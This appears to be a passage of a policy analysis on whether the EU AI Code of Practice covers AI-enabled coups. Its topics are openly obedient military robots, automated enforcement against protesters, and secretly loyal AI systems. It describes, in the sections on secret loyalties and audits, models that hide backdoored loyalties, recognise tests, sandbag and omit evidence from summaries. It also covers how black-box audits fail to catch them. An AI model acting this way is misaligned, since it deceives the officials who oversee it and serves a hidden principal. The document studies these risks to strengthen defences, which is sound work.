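Stephan and Chenoweth (2008), in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, compared major resistance campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that nonviolent ones succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. Part of their explanation is that security forces are more likely to disobey when they face unarmed people. Soldiers who shoot at a peaceful crowd aren't protecting themselves, as they would be against armed insurgents, and they have to think about the political and personal consequences.

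Their explanation also includes "backfire", in which violence against peaceful protesters harms the government that ordered it. Its supporters stop obeying, more of the public joins in, and other countries condemn the government.

Chenoweth writes in Dawson College's *Changing sides doesn't always make for transformation* (2017) that defections by security forces "dramatically increase the chances" of success for nonviolent resistance, a finding based on more than 100 campaigns. Gates and colleagues also report that such defections substantially raise a nonviolent campaign's chances, and that widespread defection ends the conflict relatively quickly, as brutal repression also can.

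These findings don't show that defection decided every uprising in which it occurred. If soldiers join the side they expect to win, some defect because the campaign is already succeeding. Defection doesn't guarantee democracy either. Egypt's army stood aside in 2011 while crowds brought down President Hosni Mubarak, and two years later it removed his elected successor.

Even so, the research suggests that replacing soldiers with machines would hurt peaceful movements most. Armed rebels can shoot down a drone, but peaceful protesters have often won partly because the people facing them stopped obeying orders, and they could rely on that much less if they faced machines. Repression might still lose the government support abroad and among the public, but the backlash would matter less inside the security forces, because fewer people there could act on their disgust.

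### Singular loyalty

An institution can end up with AI that openly obeys one leader even if nobody is planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army rushes to buy AI-controlled robots because a rival power is threatening war. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first. The robots pass every ordinary exercise, and the omission matters only when the head of state gives an illegal order.

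In another scenario, a popular president demands that the whole executive branch use AI systems that put presidential directives first and run only minimal legal checks. The press protests and officials resign, but the courts allow the systems. The resignations help the president because AI can fill the vacant posts.

The problem is worse when many units run copies of the same model. Suppose a coup needs ten units, and each human commander has a 20% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all ten obey is 0.8^10, or about 11%. If all ten units run the same model, and that model has a 20% chance of refusing, the chance that they all obey is 80%. The true gap is smaller, because human commanders watch each other and so aren't independent. Buying military AI from several suppliers, as Forethought recommends, would restore some of that independence.

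A leader doesn't need to replace everyone who might refuse orders. If thirty technicians can run a force that used to need 600 soldiers, the leader needs only thirty loyal people and can choose them carefully. Replacing everyone is an extreme case, because machines need fuel, repairs, spare parts and electricity, and people will probably provide most of these for a long time. But Forethought expects that sufficiently advanced AI could eventually replace even the leader's closest supporters, and enough other workers to make strikes ineffective.

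If the 1991 coup plotters had sent an AI force to the Russian parliament, they would only have had to give it the order. They wouldn't have had to tell it the story they told the public, that Gorbachev was ill.

Plotters might still have to mislead an AI system that has some legal safeguards. Forethought suggests that military leaders could use AI to craft justifications that lead military AI systems to support a coup. If General Armada had told his lie about the Spanish king's wishes to an AI system commanding the tanks instead of to General Milans, he would have distorted the behaviour of software, not of a human. Automation can therefore take a lie out of the harmful-manipulation category even when the lie and its purpose stay the same.

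### Automated enforcement

AI can also help people hold on to power. Automated enforcement means using AI to watch the population, identify opponents and penalise them, for example by freezing a bank account or denying a permit, without needing willing officials at each step.

Automated enforcement works over months or years and mainly serves to keep power that someone has already taken, whereas a sudden coup may be over in a night and requires its plotters to control a few buildings and commanders. A backsliding leader could also start automated enforcement earlier, to exhaust the opposition before an election.

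Mass surveillance used to require many people. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 staff and nearly twice as many informers, in a country of some 16 million. Much of this work is reading. If two million people attended protests in a year and an officer spent one hour on each person's file, the job would take about 1,000 full-time officers, any of whom could warn a friend or talk to a journalist. A language model with a handful of supervisors could do a first pass over the same files.

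Anthropic's chief executive points out that the US government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant (Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). Each record may reveal little, but powerful AI could automatically combine the records into a comprehensive picture of any person's life.

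A few people who control a database can break up a protest that would once have needed lines of police. In June 2022, people who had lost access to their savings in several Chinese rural banks tried to travel to Zhengzhou to protest. Many found that the health code on their phones, meant to limit the spread of Covid-19, had turned red and barred them from trains and public buildings. The city later admitted that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors, and it punished five officials. This didn't require advanced AI, but it did require somebody to enter the codes, who could then be held responsible.

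If such a system freezes a protester's bank account, the protester may not know whom to complain to. The bank may say its software flagged the account, while the ministry says it is reviewing the software. A judge can order the bank to release the money if the courts still work. But if the government has captured the courts, the protester no longer has an official who might have looked at the case and quietly approved the release.

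### The four conditions

Here is how the Code's four conditions apply to one example of each danger.

| Condition | Robots loyal to a president clear the parliament | Software freezes the accounts of protest organisers |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic distortion | Doubtful, since the deputies understand their situation correctly | Doubtful, for the same reason |
| Of human behaviour or beliefs | Yes, the deputies leave | Partly: some organisers give up, while others carry on but can't pay for anything |
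| In a large population or high-stakes decision-makers | Yes, the deputies | Yes, if the software is used against thousands of people |
| By persuasion, deception or personalised targeting | No, by force | Probably not, since the penalty does the work |

Both examples seriously affect the people the category is meant to protect. They fail mainly on the last condition, which limits the category to a closed list of means.

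The category would still cover lies that accompany the replacement of people with AI. If the president used a model to convince parliament that the robots would obey the courts, that would be deception of high-stakes decision-makers. The category would also cover a false dossier on an opponent if it persuaded a judge to approve a freeze. But the president may win parliament's approval openly during a war, and wouldn't need a dossier if the freeze didn't require a judge's approval.

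### Coercion changes behaviour too

A reader could object that the Code refers to distorting behaviour as well as beliefs. A leader who sends armed drones to circle over a crowd until it goes home has deliberately changed the crowd's behaviour. On this reading, coercion is the most direct way to distort behaviour.

The difficulty is that coercion changes behaviour by making the consequences of refusing worse, while manipulation changes it by interfering with how someone judges the choice. A protester who leaves because a drone will otherwise shoot her has judged her situation correctly, without being deceived or persuaded that the government is right.

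The definition's emphasis on hidden influence fits threats badly too, because a threat that nobody notices has no effect.

A category that covered every kind of pressure would also be too broad. Stephan and Chenoweth describe nonviolent resistance as a way of winning demands against the opponent's will through widespread noncooperation and defiance. If a trade union used a model to plan a general strike against an unlawful government, it would be trying to change the behaviour of ministers, who are high-stakes decision-makers. Under such a broad category, the strike would count as harmful manipulation.

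The best argument for including automated enforcement is the Code's phrase "personalised targeting". Freezing an account targets a particular person, and software may have chosen that person by analysing personal data. But the Code lists personalised targeting beside persuasion and deception, as a means of distorting what people think or do, so the phrase most naturally means fitting a message or experience to an individual rather than penalising them. A company could defend the wider reading, but few probably would.

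Personal threats, like blackmail, are a borderline case. In January 2014, people near clashes between protesters and police in Kyiv received a text message saying they were on record as participants in a mass disturbance. The phone companies denied sending it. A model could write a different message to every protester, mentioning a daughter's university place or a father's pension. Such messages would target a large population personally to keep people at home. They aren't clearly covered, since a true threat need not deceive anyone, but the case for covering them is much stronger than for the frozen account.

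The category covers a model that helps a government spread the false claim that its cameras can recognise every masked marcher, because the claim deceives a large population. It no longer applies if the cameras can do this and the government says so truthfully. Protesters stay at home in both cases, but they are in greater danger when the claim is true.

### How close this is in 2026

Forethought wrote in April 2025 that existing military AI systems were designed only to follow instructions, with human operators responsible for keeping within the law. Amodei defines fully autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets with no human involved, and describes the weapons in use in Ukraine as partially autonomous. Some drones there, for example, can keep following a target that a person has chosen after jamming cuts the radio link. These drones are far from a robot force that could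 occupy a capital, but their operators already can't call off an attack in the last seconds if the link is cut.

Governments are further along in using AI for desk work. Amodei says the US Defense Department and other national security agencies use Claude extensively for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Officers and analysts still decide what to do with the results. This doesn't show that any agency is using Claude to watch its own population, and Anthropic's contracts have never included that use.

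Those contracts led to an open dispute in February 2026. Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful purposes", as its spokesman Sean Parnell put it (quoted by Common Dreams). Parnell said no company would dictate how the department makes operational decisions. Amodei rejected the demand on 26 February. He was willing to keep negotiating but said the latest contract language had made "virtually no progress" on the two uses, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026).

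Amodei gives two reasons for refusing to supply fully autonomous weapons. The first is that today's models aren't reliable enough, a reason that will weaken as they improve. The second is that, without proper oversight, such weapons can't be relied on to show the critical judgement of professional troops. This concern is close to the argument about coups, and better engineering alone doesn't resolve it.

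The government responded the next day. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label that had historically been for foreign adversaries. Two courts have since reached different results under two different laws:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 March | Hegseth formally bars Anthropic from the department's supply chain under both laws |
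| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin in California issues a preliminary injunction for Anthropic |
| 27 August | Lin rules that the designation under one law was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism |
| 25 September | The federal appeals court in Washington upholds the exclusion under the other law, by 2 votes to 1 |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |
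| 18 November | The government urges the court to refuse |

*Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (Mondaq) covers the Californian case, and *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (Steptoe, 2026) covers the appeal. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports the government's opposition to a rehearing. Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

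The appeals court's reasoning matters most for singular loyalty. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would break its terms of use. The majority found it reasonable for the department to fear that people could die if the model stopped cooperating during an operation. It accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

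An army has good reason to worry about software that might stop working in battle. But the ability to refuse made Alpha's officers useful in Moscow. If armies treat that ability as a defect in a supplier's product, they will tend to buy models without it. The ruling doesn't require them to do so, and it leaves other federal agencies free to use Claude.

The dispute also shows how much the limits on these uses depend on companies. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, supports Anthropic's legal position but objects that Congress has left Americans to rely on "the whims of private companies". Anthropic says that operational decisions belong to the military and that it is concerned only with the two exceptions. A government can also change suppliers, as the Pentagon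 is now doing.

The harmful-manipulation category would add little here, because neither disputed use depends on persuading or deceiving anyone. The AI Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes.

### Law-following AI

One proposal is to design AI agents to refuse illegal orders, as a soldier might. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents able to do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts should be designed to obey human laws, because they could do things that would be illegal if a person did them. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) applies this to the state, arguing that before a government entrusts agents with its powers, it should verify that they will obey the law even when someone instructs them not to.

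A law-following AI system in Moscow would have refused to attack the elected parliament because the committee had no legal authority to order it. Alpha's officers refused for a different reason, and rumours about who was winning wouldn't have affected the system's decision.

The proposal also has an advantage over a company's own list of forbidden uses, because laws are public and elected parliaments can change them. The Pentagon says it wants AI only for lawful purposes, so in principle it should be able to accept a model that refuses unlawful ones. The disagreement would then be about who decides whether an order is lawful when it is given. Forethought points out that people may be reluctant to let a machine refuse when a commander insists that an order is legal.

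The main objection is that in a coup, and especially in a self-coup, people disagree about what the law is. Suppose a president declares an emergency and dissolves parliament. Parliament calls the decree void, but a constitutional court full of the president's allies upholds it. If the AI system follows the court, the president can get an obedient army by packing the court first. If it follows its own reading of the constitution, software settles a grave constitutional dispute. Forethought also raises this problem, and adds that a system may lack the context to judge whether an action is illegal.

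Developers could have the system refuse to use force whenever the authorities seriously disagree, but refusing isn't neutral. It would have helped the government in Spain in 1981, when the plotters needed more troops to join them. In Japan in 1936 it could have helped the rebels, because the government needed soldiers to put them down. Refusing is probably still the better default for a machine that can kill.

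Law-following AI would offer less protection against automated enforcement, much of which may be legal. Amodei argues that some mass surveillance is lawful only because the law hasn't caught up with AI. A law-following agent could buy people's records, assemble profiles of them and reject their permit applications without breaking the law. If a captured parliament made it a crime to organise a march, the agent might have to help enforce that law.

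There are also doubts about whether the proposal would work. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines its legal foundations and technical feasibility. The legal innovation is to give AI agents legal duties without making them legal persons. The technical problem is that a model might follow the law in every test and then break it when the order is real, for example because it has a hidden loyalty.

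The Code comes close to this idea in Appendix 1.3, which lists "lawlessness" among the tendencies that could lead to systemic risk. It defines the term partly as acting without reasonable regard to the legal duties of "similarly situated persons". A robot guard that storms a parliament on an illegal order would fit that description, because a human guard would have a duty to refuse. But the appendix lists lawlessness as a possible source of risk for companies to consider, not as a fifth risk that they must always assess. A robot guard that obeys the packed court also might not count as lawless.

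## Does it cover AI systems that are secretly loyal to one person or group?

A robot guard that is secretly loyal to someone other than its owner could follow the law in every test and still storm a parliament. Unlike open obedience, a secret loyalty works only while the people who rely on the system are wrong about whom it serves. Secret loyalties therefore fit the harmful-manipulation category much better than openly obedient robots or frozen bank accounts do.

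### What counts as a secret loyalty

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, defines a loyalty as secret if nobody has disclosed it to the model's operators, auditors or users. The paper calls the actor the model serves the "principal", which could be, for example, a hostile state or an executive at an AI company. *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a summary of the paper, adds that someone must have caused the loyalty on purpose.

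In July 2025, xAI's model Grok 4 was consulting Elon Musk's stated views before it answered some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and came from the model's information about who had made it. If so, Grok wasn't secretly loyal by this definition, which requires intent, but users who didn't know about the behaviour were still getting answers that relied on Musk's opinions.

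A secret loyalty can be narrow or broad. A narrowly loyal model behaves normally until a particular situation arises, and may then do only one thing. A broadly loyal model looks for chances in every conversation to help the person or group it serves, and chooses how to help. Forethought counts a system as secretly loyal only if it pursues its true controller's interests reliably and flexibly. But a narrow loyalty might be enough for a coup, since the plotter may only need the army's drones to ignore their commanders' orders for one night.

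### Who could create one

Forethought thinks an executive at a leading AI company is the most likely person to give an AI system a secret loyalty, but a government official, a senior employee or a foreign power could also do it.

*AI Integrity* (2026) compares what different attackers could do. A foreign state has almost no budget limits and can break into networks, recruit employees or compromise suppliers, though it risks sanctions if caught. An ordinary insider knows the systems and has legitimate access, but can reach only what one person's job allows. A chief executive has fewer of these problems because he already has access, can assign staff and computing power to the work, and can tell anyone who asks that it is confidential.

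In April 2025, Forethought wrote that it would be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent AI system without anyone noticing, because it would take so much technical work. But if AI systems take over a company's research and answer only to its leader, few people may be left to notice.

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* lists three conditions that must all hold before a secret loyalty could cause a catastrophe. One is that the principal can train the model to be loyal.

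### How it could reach later models

AI companies increasingly use their models to help build the next ones. A secretly loyal model doing this work could make its successors loyal to the same person. Forethought expects this to be much easier than creating the first loyalty, because models that might have detected and opposed the first attempt would now be helping. People who still supervise the work could catch the attempt. According to Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, the danger becomes most serious once AI matches human experts at AI research.

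An army that checks a system when buying it may therefore be too late, because the system may descend from models that were already loyal to someone else and worked hard to help it pass. A defence contractor could also unknowingly build the same loyalty into its weapons by using the leading AI company's models to design them. If the AI company is far ahead of everyone else, it may be the only organisation with the expertise to check its own product.

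### What audits have found

In a 2025 Anthropic exercise, researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training scored it, and to conceal that aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams searched for the aim without knowing what it was, and three found it. That is encouraging, but the exercise involved only one model, and its hidden aim had nothing to do with serving a person. The same teams also can't repeat the search now that they know the answer.

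Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, which can start from scratch on each attempt. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One was a secret loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The investigator examined every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each attempt and succeeded if any was right.

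It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone. The best additional tool, which had the model continue varied pieces of text outside the chat format, raised this to 58.0%. Results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. The average across all tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest, and nobody knows which group future advanced models will resemble. The figures also cover all 14 behaviours, including habits such as flattery that appear in normal conversation, so they don't show how often an investigator would find a secret loyalty.

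Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested this more directly. They used small models that encouraged extreme acts in favour of one politician, but only in narrow circumstances, and varied how much the auditors knew in advance. The auditors could question the models in several ways but couldn't look inside them. The table gives the results for the three main model sizes.

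| What the auditors knew | How often a set of prepared prompts exposed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| When this loyalty appears, but not whom it serves | 0% |
| Whom this loyalty serves, but not when it appears | 0–17%, depending on model and method |

Each percentage is based on 30 answers, so the best result, 17%, means five answers. With samples this small, the true rate could be several per cent even where the result was 0%. But an automated auditor that held longer conversations also couldn't reliably tell loyal models from ordinary ones in any of these four situations.

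Audits can also raise false alarms. When the automated auditor knew whom the loyalty served and when it appeared, the smallest loyal model gave loyal-looking answers in 40% of audits, while the same model without the loyalty training did so in 70%. An extreme prompt can draw an extreme answer even from a model with no secret loyalty.

Lamerton and Roger got clearer results by comparing politicians. Again with full knowledge of the loyalty, they gave one of the models the same kind of prompts about its real principal and four other politicians. The behaviour appeared in 18% of answers about the real principal and 4–8% of answers about each of the others. Auditors with a well-founded suspicion can therefore test it, but those without one have to try many combinations of principal and circumstance. Running 20 audits of each combination of 50 possible principals and 100 possible circumstances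 would take 100,000 audits.

Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate how worrying 100 random training examples were. When one in eight examples was malicious, five of the seven with the highest rating were malicious. When only one in 32 was malicious, one of the three with the highest rating was. Finding even one malicious example could prompt an investigation, though the researchers warn that this check might miss subtler attacks. The check also requires the real training data, which a chief executive who is hiding something is unlikely to hand over.

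These results are more informative about narrow loyalties than broad ones. A loyalty that almost never affects a model's behaviour is hard to find, while a model that constantly favours its principal would leave more evidence. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* treats it as an open question whether current methods can produce the broad kind. The researchers also think it helps defenders that a secret loyalty has a specific beneficiary, because auditors can look for special treatment of particular people.

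A model may also recognise a test and behave differently during it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Sheshadri and colleagues describe a game in which auditors tried to identify models that deliberately underperformed. They found that questioning the models from outside wasn't enough to pick them out. Other methods looked promising after the game, but by then the researchers knew which models were underperforming, and they caution that this is weak evidence the methods would have worked without that knowledge. The game involved only ten models and one team of auditors, so it can't give a reliable detection rate.

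### Why a secret loyalty might be harmful manipulation

The Code's glossary gives underperforming in a test as its example of deception by evading oversight. A system that behaves impeccably because it recognises an inspection does much the same thing. It creates a false belief about itself to get past the people who could stop it.

The category's other conditions fit secretly loyal systems better than they fit robots that openly obey a president. Someone created the loyalty for a purpose, so the distortion is strategic. The officials who buy the system for an army, or approve its use, are high-stakes decision-makers. The deception distorts their behaviour as well as their beliefs, because they sign a contract they would refuse if they knew the truth. The influence is also hard to detect, which the category emphasises.

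The model may go on to deceive officials more directly. Forethought expects that secretly loyal systems could give their principal's opponents misleading advice on technical and strategic questions. Policy Gradients' *Conflict of Interest*, an article about hidden objectives in government AI, describes a model that becomes "blind" to intelligence that would incriminate the actor it favours. A minister who reads such a model's summary would conclude that the evidence implicates nobody in particular. Omitting evidence from a summary presented as complete creates a false belief, so it goes further than staying silent.

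The plan also depends on deception, because no defence ministry would knowingly buy weapons that obey a businessman. If a company found the hidden loyalty before the sale, it would prevent both the deception and the coup.

### Why it might not be

The strongest objection to counting secret loyalty as manipulation is that the final harm comes from the AI's obedience. During Spain's 1981 coup attempt, General Juste could change his mind once he saw through the plotters' lie. But if a minister discovers that a fleet of drones is secretly loyal to a plotter while the drones are surrounding parliament, they will keep obeying the plotter. The plotter needed the lie to get the drones into the army, but no longer needs anyone to believe it once the coup is under way.

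It is also debatable whether a secretly loyal model deceives anyone. A model with a narrow loyalty may never have encountered the situation that activates it. In that case, every answer it has given is accurate, and an honest model would have given the same ones. Officials believe that it serves them because its maker said so and because it has never done anything else. The maker is arguably lying about the model, but the category concerns what a model enables, and the maker could tell that lie without an advanced model.

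The best reply is that the sales pitch alone wouldn't persuade a competent ministry. Officials insist on tests, and the model's good behaviour in those tests makes the lie credible. But a model with a dormant fault that nobody put there would behave just as well and be just as convincing, so the reply stretches the glossary's definition of deception a long way.

The category's usual measurements don't help much either. A secretly loyal model could be unpersuasive, scoring no better than the printed cards in Google's experiments. Loyalty is also hard to fit into capability tiers, because two equally capable models can serve different people. Lamerton and Roger's smallest model was tiny by current standards, yet auditors struggled to find its loyalty. Capability affects how much damage a secretly loyal model can do, but a company could measure capability precisely without learning anything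 about the model's loyalty.

### A defence ministry buys a disloyal system

Suppose a European defence ministry buys an AI system that controls its drones and summarises intelligence for the minister. The maker's chief executive secretly had it built to put his orders above the ministry's. Forethought describes a similar scenario in the United States, in which the head of a government AI project makes every new system loyal to himself. The armed forces then deploy drones and tanks that are loyal to him, and combat robots surround the White House on his orders.

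The table compares two readings of the category. The generous one covers cases where the model helps to mislead important people, while the strict one covers only cases where the model itself gives them false information or hides something from them.

| Stage | Generous reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| The chief executive has the loyalty built in | Not covered, unless the model helps to mislead the company's board | Not covered |
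| Sales staff assure the minister that the system obeys only the ministry | Covered, because the model's good behaviour makes the claim believable | Not covered, because people tell the lie |
| The system passes the ministry's tests | Covered, because the officials who approve it draw a false conclusion | Covered at most if the system recognises the tests and hides its loyalty |
| It leaves evidence against the chief executive out of an intelligence summary | Covered | Covered, if the minister takes the summary to be complete |
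| Its drones surround parliament | Not covered, because this is force | Not covered |
| It sends other commanders a false message that the drones are on exercise | Covered | Covered |

The tests matter most because they are the ministry's last good chance to stop the plot. The engineers who run them probably aren't high-stakes decision-makers, but their report goes to the officials who approve the purchase. The category doesn't require the model to communicate with its targets directly, so it arguably covers a model that misleads those officials through the report. That argument is weaker if a junior team makes the decision and nobody senior reads the report.

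The ministry has good reasons to search hard for secret loyalty to the system's developer. Policy Gradients argues that the US executive branch has a strong incentive to catch a model that favours its developer, and that government specialists can and should test for this. A European ministry has the same interest. It can easily list the people the system might favour, starting with the developer's chief executive, and compare how the system treats him with how it treats the heads of rival companies. The ministry would be much less eager to look if the system were secretly loyal to the minister.

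*A research agenda for secret loyalties* recommends that governments get their evaluation tools from a source independent of the system they are testing. After the purchase, a separate program that monitors the system's actions could limit it to small, subtle acts of disloyalty. Independence matters here too, because someone who can tamper with the system's training may also be able to tamper with the maker's monitoring program.

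Whether the Code covers this example also depends on which model the drones use, because the Code covers only general-purpose models. If the drones run on a model that the company also sells to European businesses, the company must assess that model and consider the systems in which others can foreseeably use it. If the company builds a separate model solely for the ministry, the assessment may not cover it, especially given the AI Act's military exclusion.

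### What each reading would require

On the generous reading, the company should write a scenario in which its model deceives the people who approve it for use in government. It would then have to search for hidden loyalties with the best available methods, which currently means examining the training data as well as questioning the model. Although the category doesn't cover the attack on parliament, this search would address most of the danger, because a loyalty discovered before the sale is of little use to the plotter.

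The generous reading works best when the company is honest and the culprit is a foreign state or a rogue employee. The company wants to find the loyalty, and the duty gives it a reason to pay for the search. The reading works much less well when the culprit runs the company, because staff who knew about the loyalty would have a strong reason to leave it out of the scenarios and tests. Outside evaluators could still find it, but Lamerton and Roger's results suggest they would struggle if they could only question the model.

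On the strict reading, the category covers a secretly loyal model that doctors an intelligence summary or sends commanders a false message. It might also cover a model that recognises a test and conceals its loyalty. It doesn't cover a model whose loyalty has no effect on its behaviour until the coup, when it directs drones to attack parliament. A company could therefore run its persuasion experiments and report a low score without ever checking whether the model is secretly loyal to anyone.

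The generous reading is better for a model that actively hides its loyalty from testers, since the glossary gives almost exactly that example. The text is much less clear about a dormant loyalty, and a company could reasonably defend the strict reading there.

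## Do the other parts of the Code cover what is left?

A company that reads the manipulation category strictly might still find a secret loyalty in its model, because a separate part of the Code calls for checking training data for tampering. Other provisions deal with hacking, models that escape human control, and concentration of power. They work best against outsiders who break into a system, and much less well against presidents, generals and chief executives who already control one.

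### Cyber offence

The cyber-offence category covers "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems". Samwald and colleagues give automating the discovery of software flaws and scaling up attacks as examples. Using a model to black out the capital, disable the army's radios or take over another unit's drones would easily fit this description. Hacking military communications to convince officers that the coup has succeeded falls under both cyber offence and manipulation.

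Developers can also measure hacking more easily than most other skills a coup needs. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sketches one possible tier, which a model reaches if it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. The result doesn't depend on the hacker's motive, so safeguards against criminals who hack for money would also hinder some coup plotters.

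But the safeguards are mostly designed to stop unknown users. At this tier, METR's template includes identity checks for anyone who wants to use the model's advanced hacking abilities, and a defence ministry would pass them.

People in power often don't need to hack anything. A president who already commands military drones, for example, doesn't have to break into them. After Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021, the new authorities ordered phone companies to cut off mobile internet, and the companies complied.

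The term "large-scale" leaves another gap. Reading one general's messages could decide whether a coup succeeds, but a company could reasonably say that hacking a single phone isn't a large-scale attack.

### Loss of control

Signatories must also assess the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". In a coup with obedient AI, at least one human keeps that ability, so whether this risk covers such a coup depends on which humans the definition refers to.

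| Who counts as "humans" | Drones secretly loyal to their maker's chief executive | Robots that openly obey a president |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone at all | No loss of control, because the chief executive can direct them | No loss of control, because the president can direct them |
| The people entitled to direct the system | Loss of control, because the ministry that bought them can't direct them | No loss of control while the president is lawfully in command |
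| Society, acting through its lawful institutions | Loss of control | Loss of control, if courts and parliament can't stop them |

Most of the causes that Samwald and colleagues list describe a model that escapes everyone's control. They include self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to goal modification, none of which an obedient robot shows. This favours the narrowest reading, under which neither example counts.

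However, there is a decent case for counting the people entitled to direct the system. The listed causes also include deception and "misalignment with human intent", and drones that ignore the ministry's orders are misaligned with the ministry's intent. The ministry would have the same problem if the drones had developed a goal of their own, and testers would look for a hidden goal in both cases. A company that searches seriously for hidden goals under this heading might therefore discover a secret loyalty. Under the Code's recitals, signatories should also interpret doubtful parts of Appendix 1 in good faith, considering how probable and severe the harm is.

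Reading "loss of control" to include loss of control by society as a whole is harder to defend. A court can normally order a ministry to switch off a system, and somebody at the ministry will do it. If the robots guard their own control room and obey only the president, the court does lose that ability. But it loses it because the president defies the court, as he might over a ruling on taxes. If that counted as loss of control, a company that ignored a court order about an ordinary chatbot would also have caused one. The drafters would probably have mentioned unlawful control if they had meant to include it.

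Safeguards against loss of control can help a plotter. Suppose an army's robots refuse illegal orders, and a general tells engineers to retrain them to obey him. The Code treats "resistance to goal modification" as a warning sign, but if the robots don't resist the retraining, the general gets an obedient force. Appendix 1.3 refers only to "harmful" resistance, so a company could argue that this resistance is benign. Still, developers have good reason to want models that accept correction, because a model can be wrong about the law.

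### Security against insiders

Commitment 6 requires signatories to protect their models against theft and unauthorised release or access. Each company names the attackers it intends to stop, which must include insiders. The glossary lists "senior management" first among its examples of insider threats, so the drafters considered that a company's own leaders might be dangerous.

Appendix 4 sets out measures against insiders:

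- background checks on people who could obtain the parameters of an unreleased model (the numbers that make up the trained model)
- limits on how many people have the least restricted access to those parameters
- training for staff in recognising and reporting insider threats
- integrity tests of personnel
- checks of training data for signs of tampering.

The data checks matter most for secret loyalties. In Lamerton and Roger's experiments, examining the training data worked better than questioning the model.

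A rogue researcher who adds malicious examples to the training data would face all of these measures, but a chief executive who did the same would face much weaker ones. Commitment 6 concerns unauthorised access, release and theft, and the chief executive's access is authorised. The people who check the data also work for him. The Code calls for outside security reviews only if the company's own expertise is inadequate. It is also unclear whether a plan that the whole leadership supports is a "hostile" operation, as the glossary's definition requires.

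Commitment 8 offers some protection through company governance. A company can meet the commitment's main requirement by having a board committee or an independent body oversee risk management. At least one executive who monitors risk must have no responsibility for research or products, and someone must report to the board on whether the safeguards are adequate. These measures could stop a chief executive who acts alone if an independent board learns of his plan, but they would do little if he controls the board.

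A worried employee could also go to the authorities. Samwald and colleagues treat a policy of not retaliating against such employees as one sign of a healthy risk culture. But in a statement in the Future of Life Institute's edition, the drafting chairs acknowledge that existing legal protections are limited. They recommend a dedicated channel at the AI Office for whistleblowers to communicate anonymously.

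A company's approach to insiders can change considerably, as Anthropic's has. In May 2025, the company excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its "ASL-3" security standard had to stop, according to its change log (Anthropic, 2026). The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) goes much further. It recommends that once AI can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, developers stop insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around internal rules on use.

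That is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it alone. The company does plan to log all its critical development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious insiders and for training data that conflicts with Claude's constitution. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can also request outside reviews of its risk reports. A chief executive would find these checks harder to evade than a data check by his own staff, though he might still influence how the company builds the logging system.

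### Concentration of power as a candidate risk

If a coup fits none of the four listed risks, a signatory can still consider it in the open search. Appendix 1.1 includes "risks from concentration of power" among the examples that signatories use to compile candidate risks. This wording is broad enough to cover planning, armed force and automated enforcement, and it doesn't require anyone to show that the plotters deceived people.

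But a candidate becomes an identified systemic risk only if it meets three criteria from the AI Act's definition, which Appendix 1.2 calls "essential characteristics".

**It must be specific to high-impact capabilities.** Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, distinguish three ways to read this:

| What must be specific to the most advanced models? | Would AI-enabled coups qualify? |
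|---|---|
| The whole category of risk | No, because older models can also help plotters a little |
| The level of risk | Yes, if the newest models make a coup much more likely or more harmful |
| Nothing: the risk need only come from capabilities that these models have, even if older models share them | Yes |

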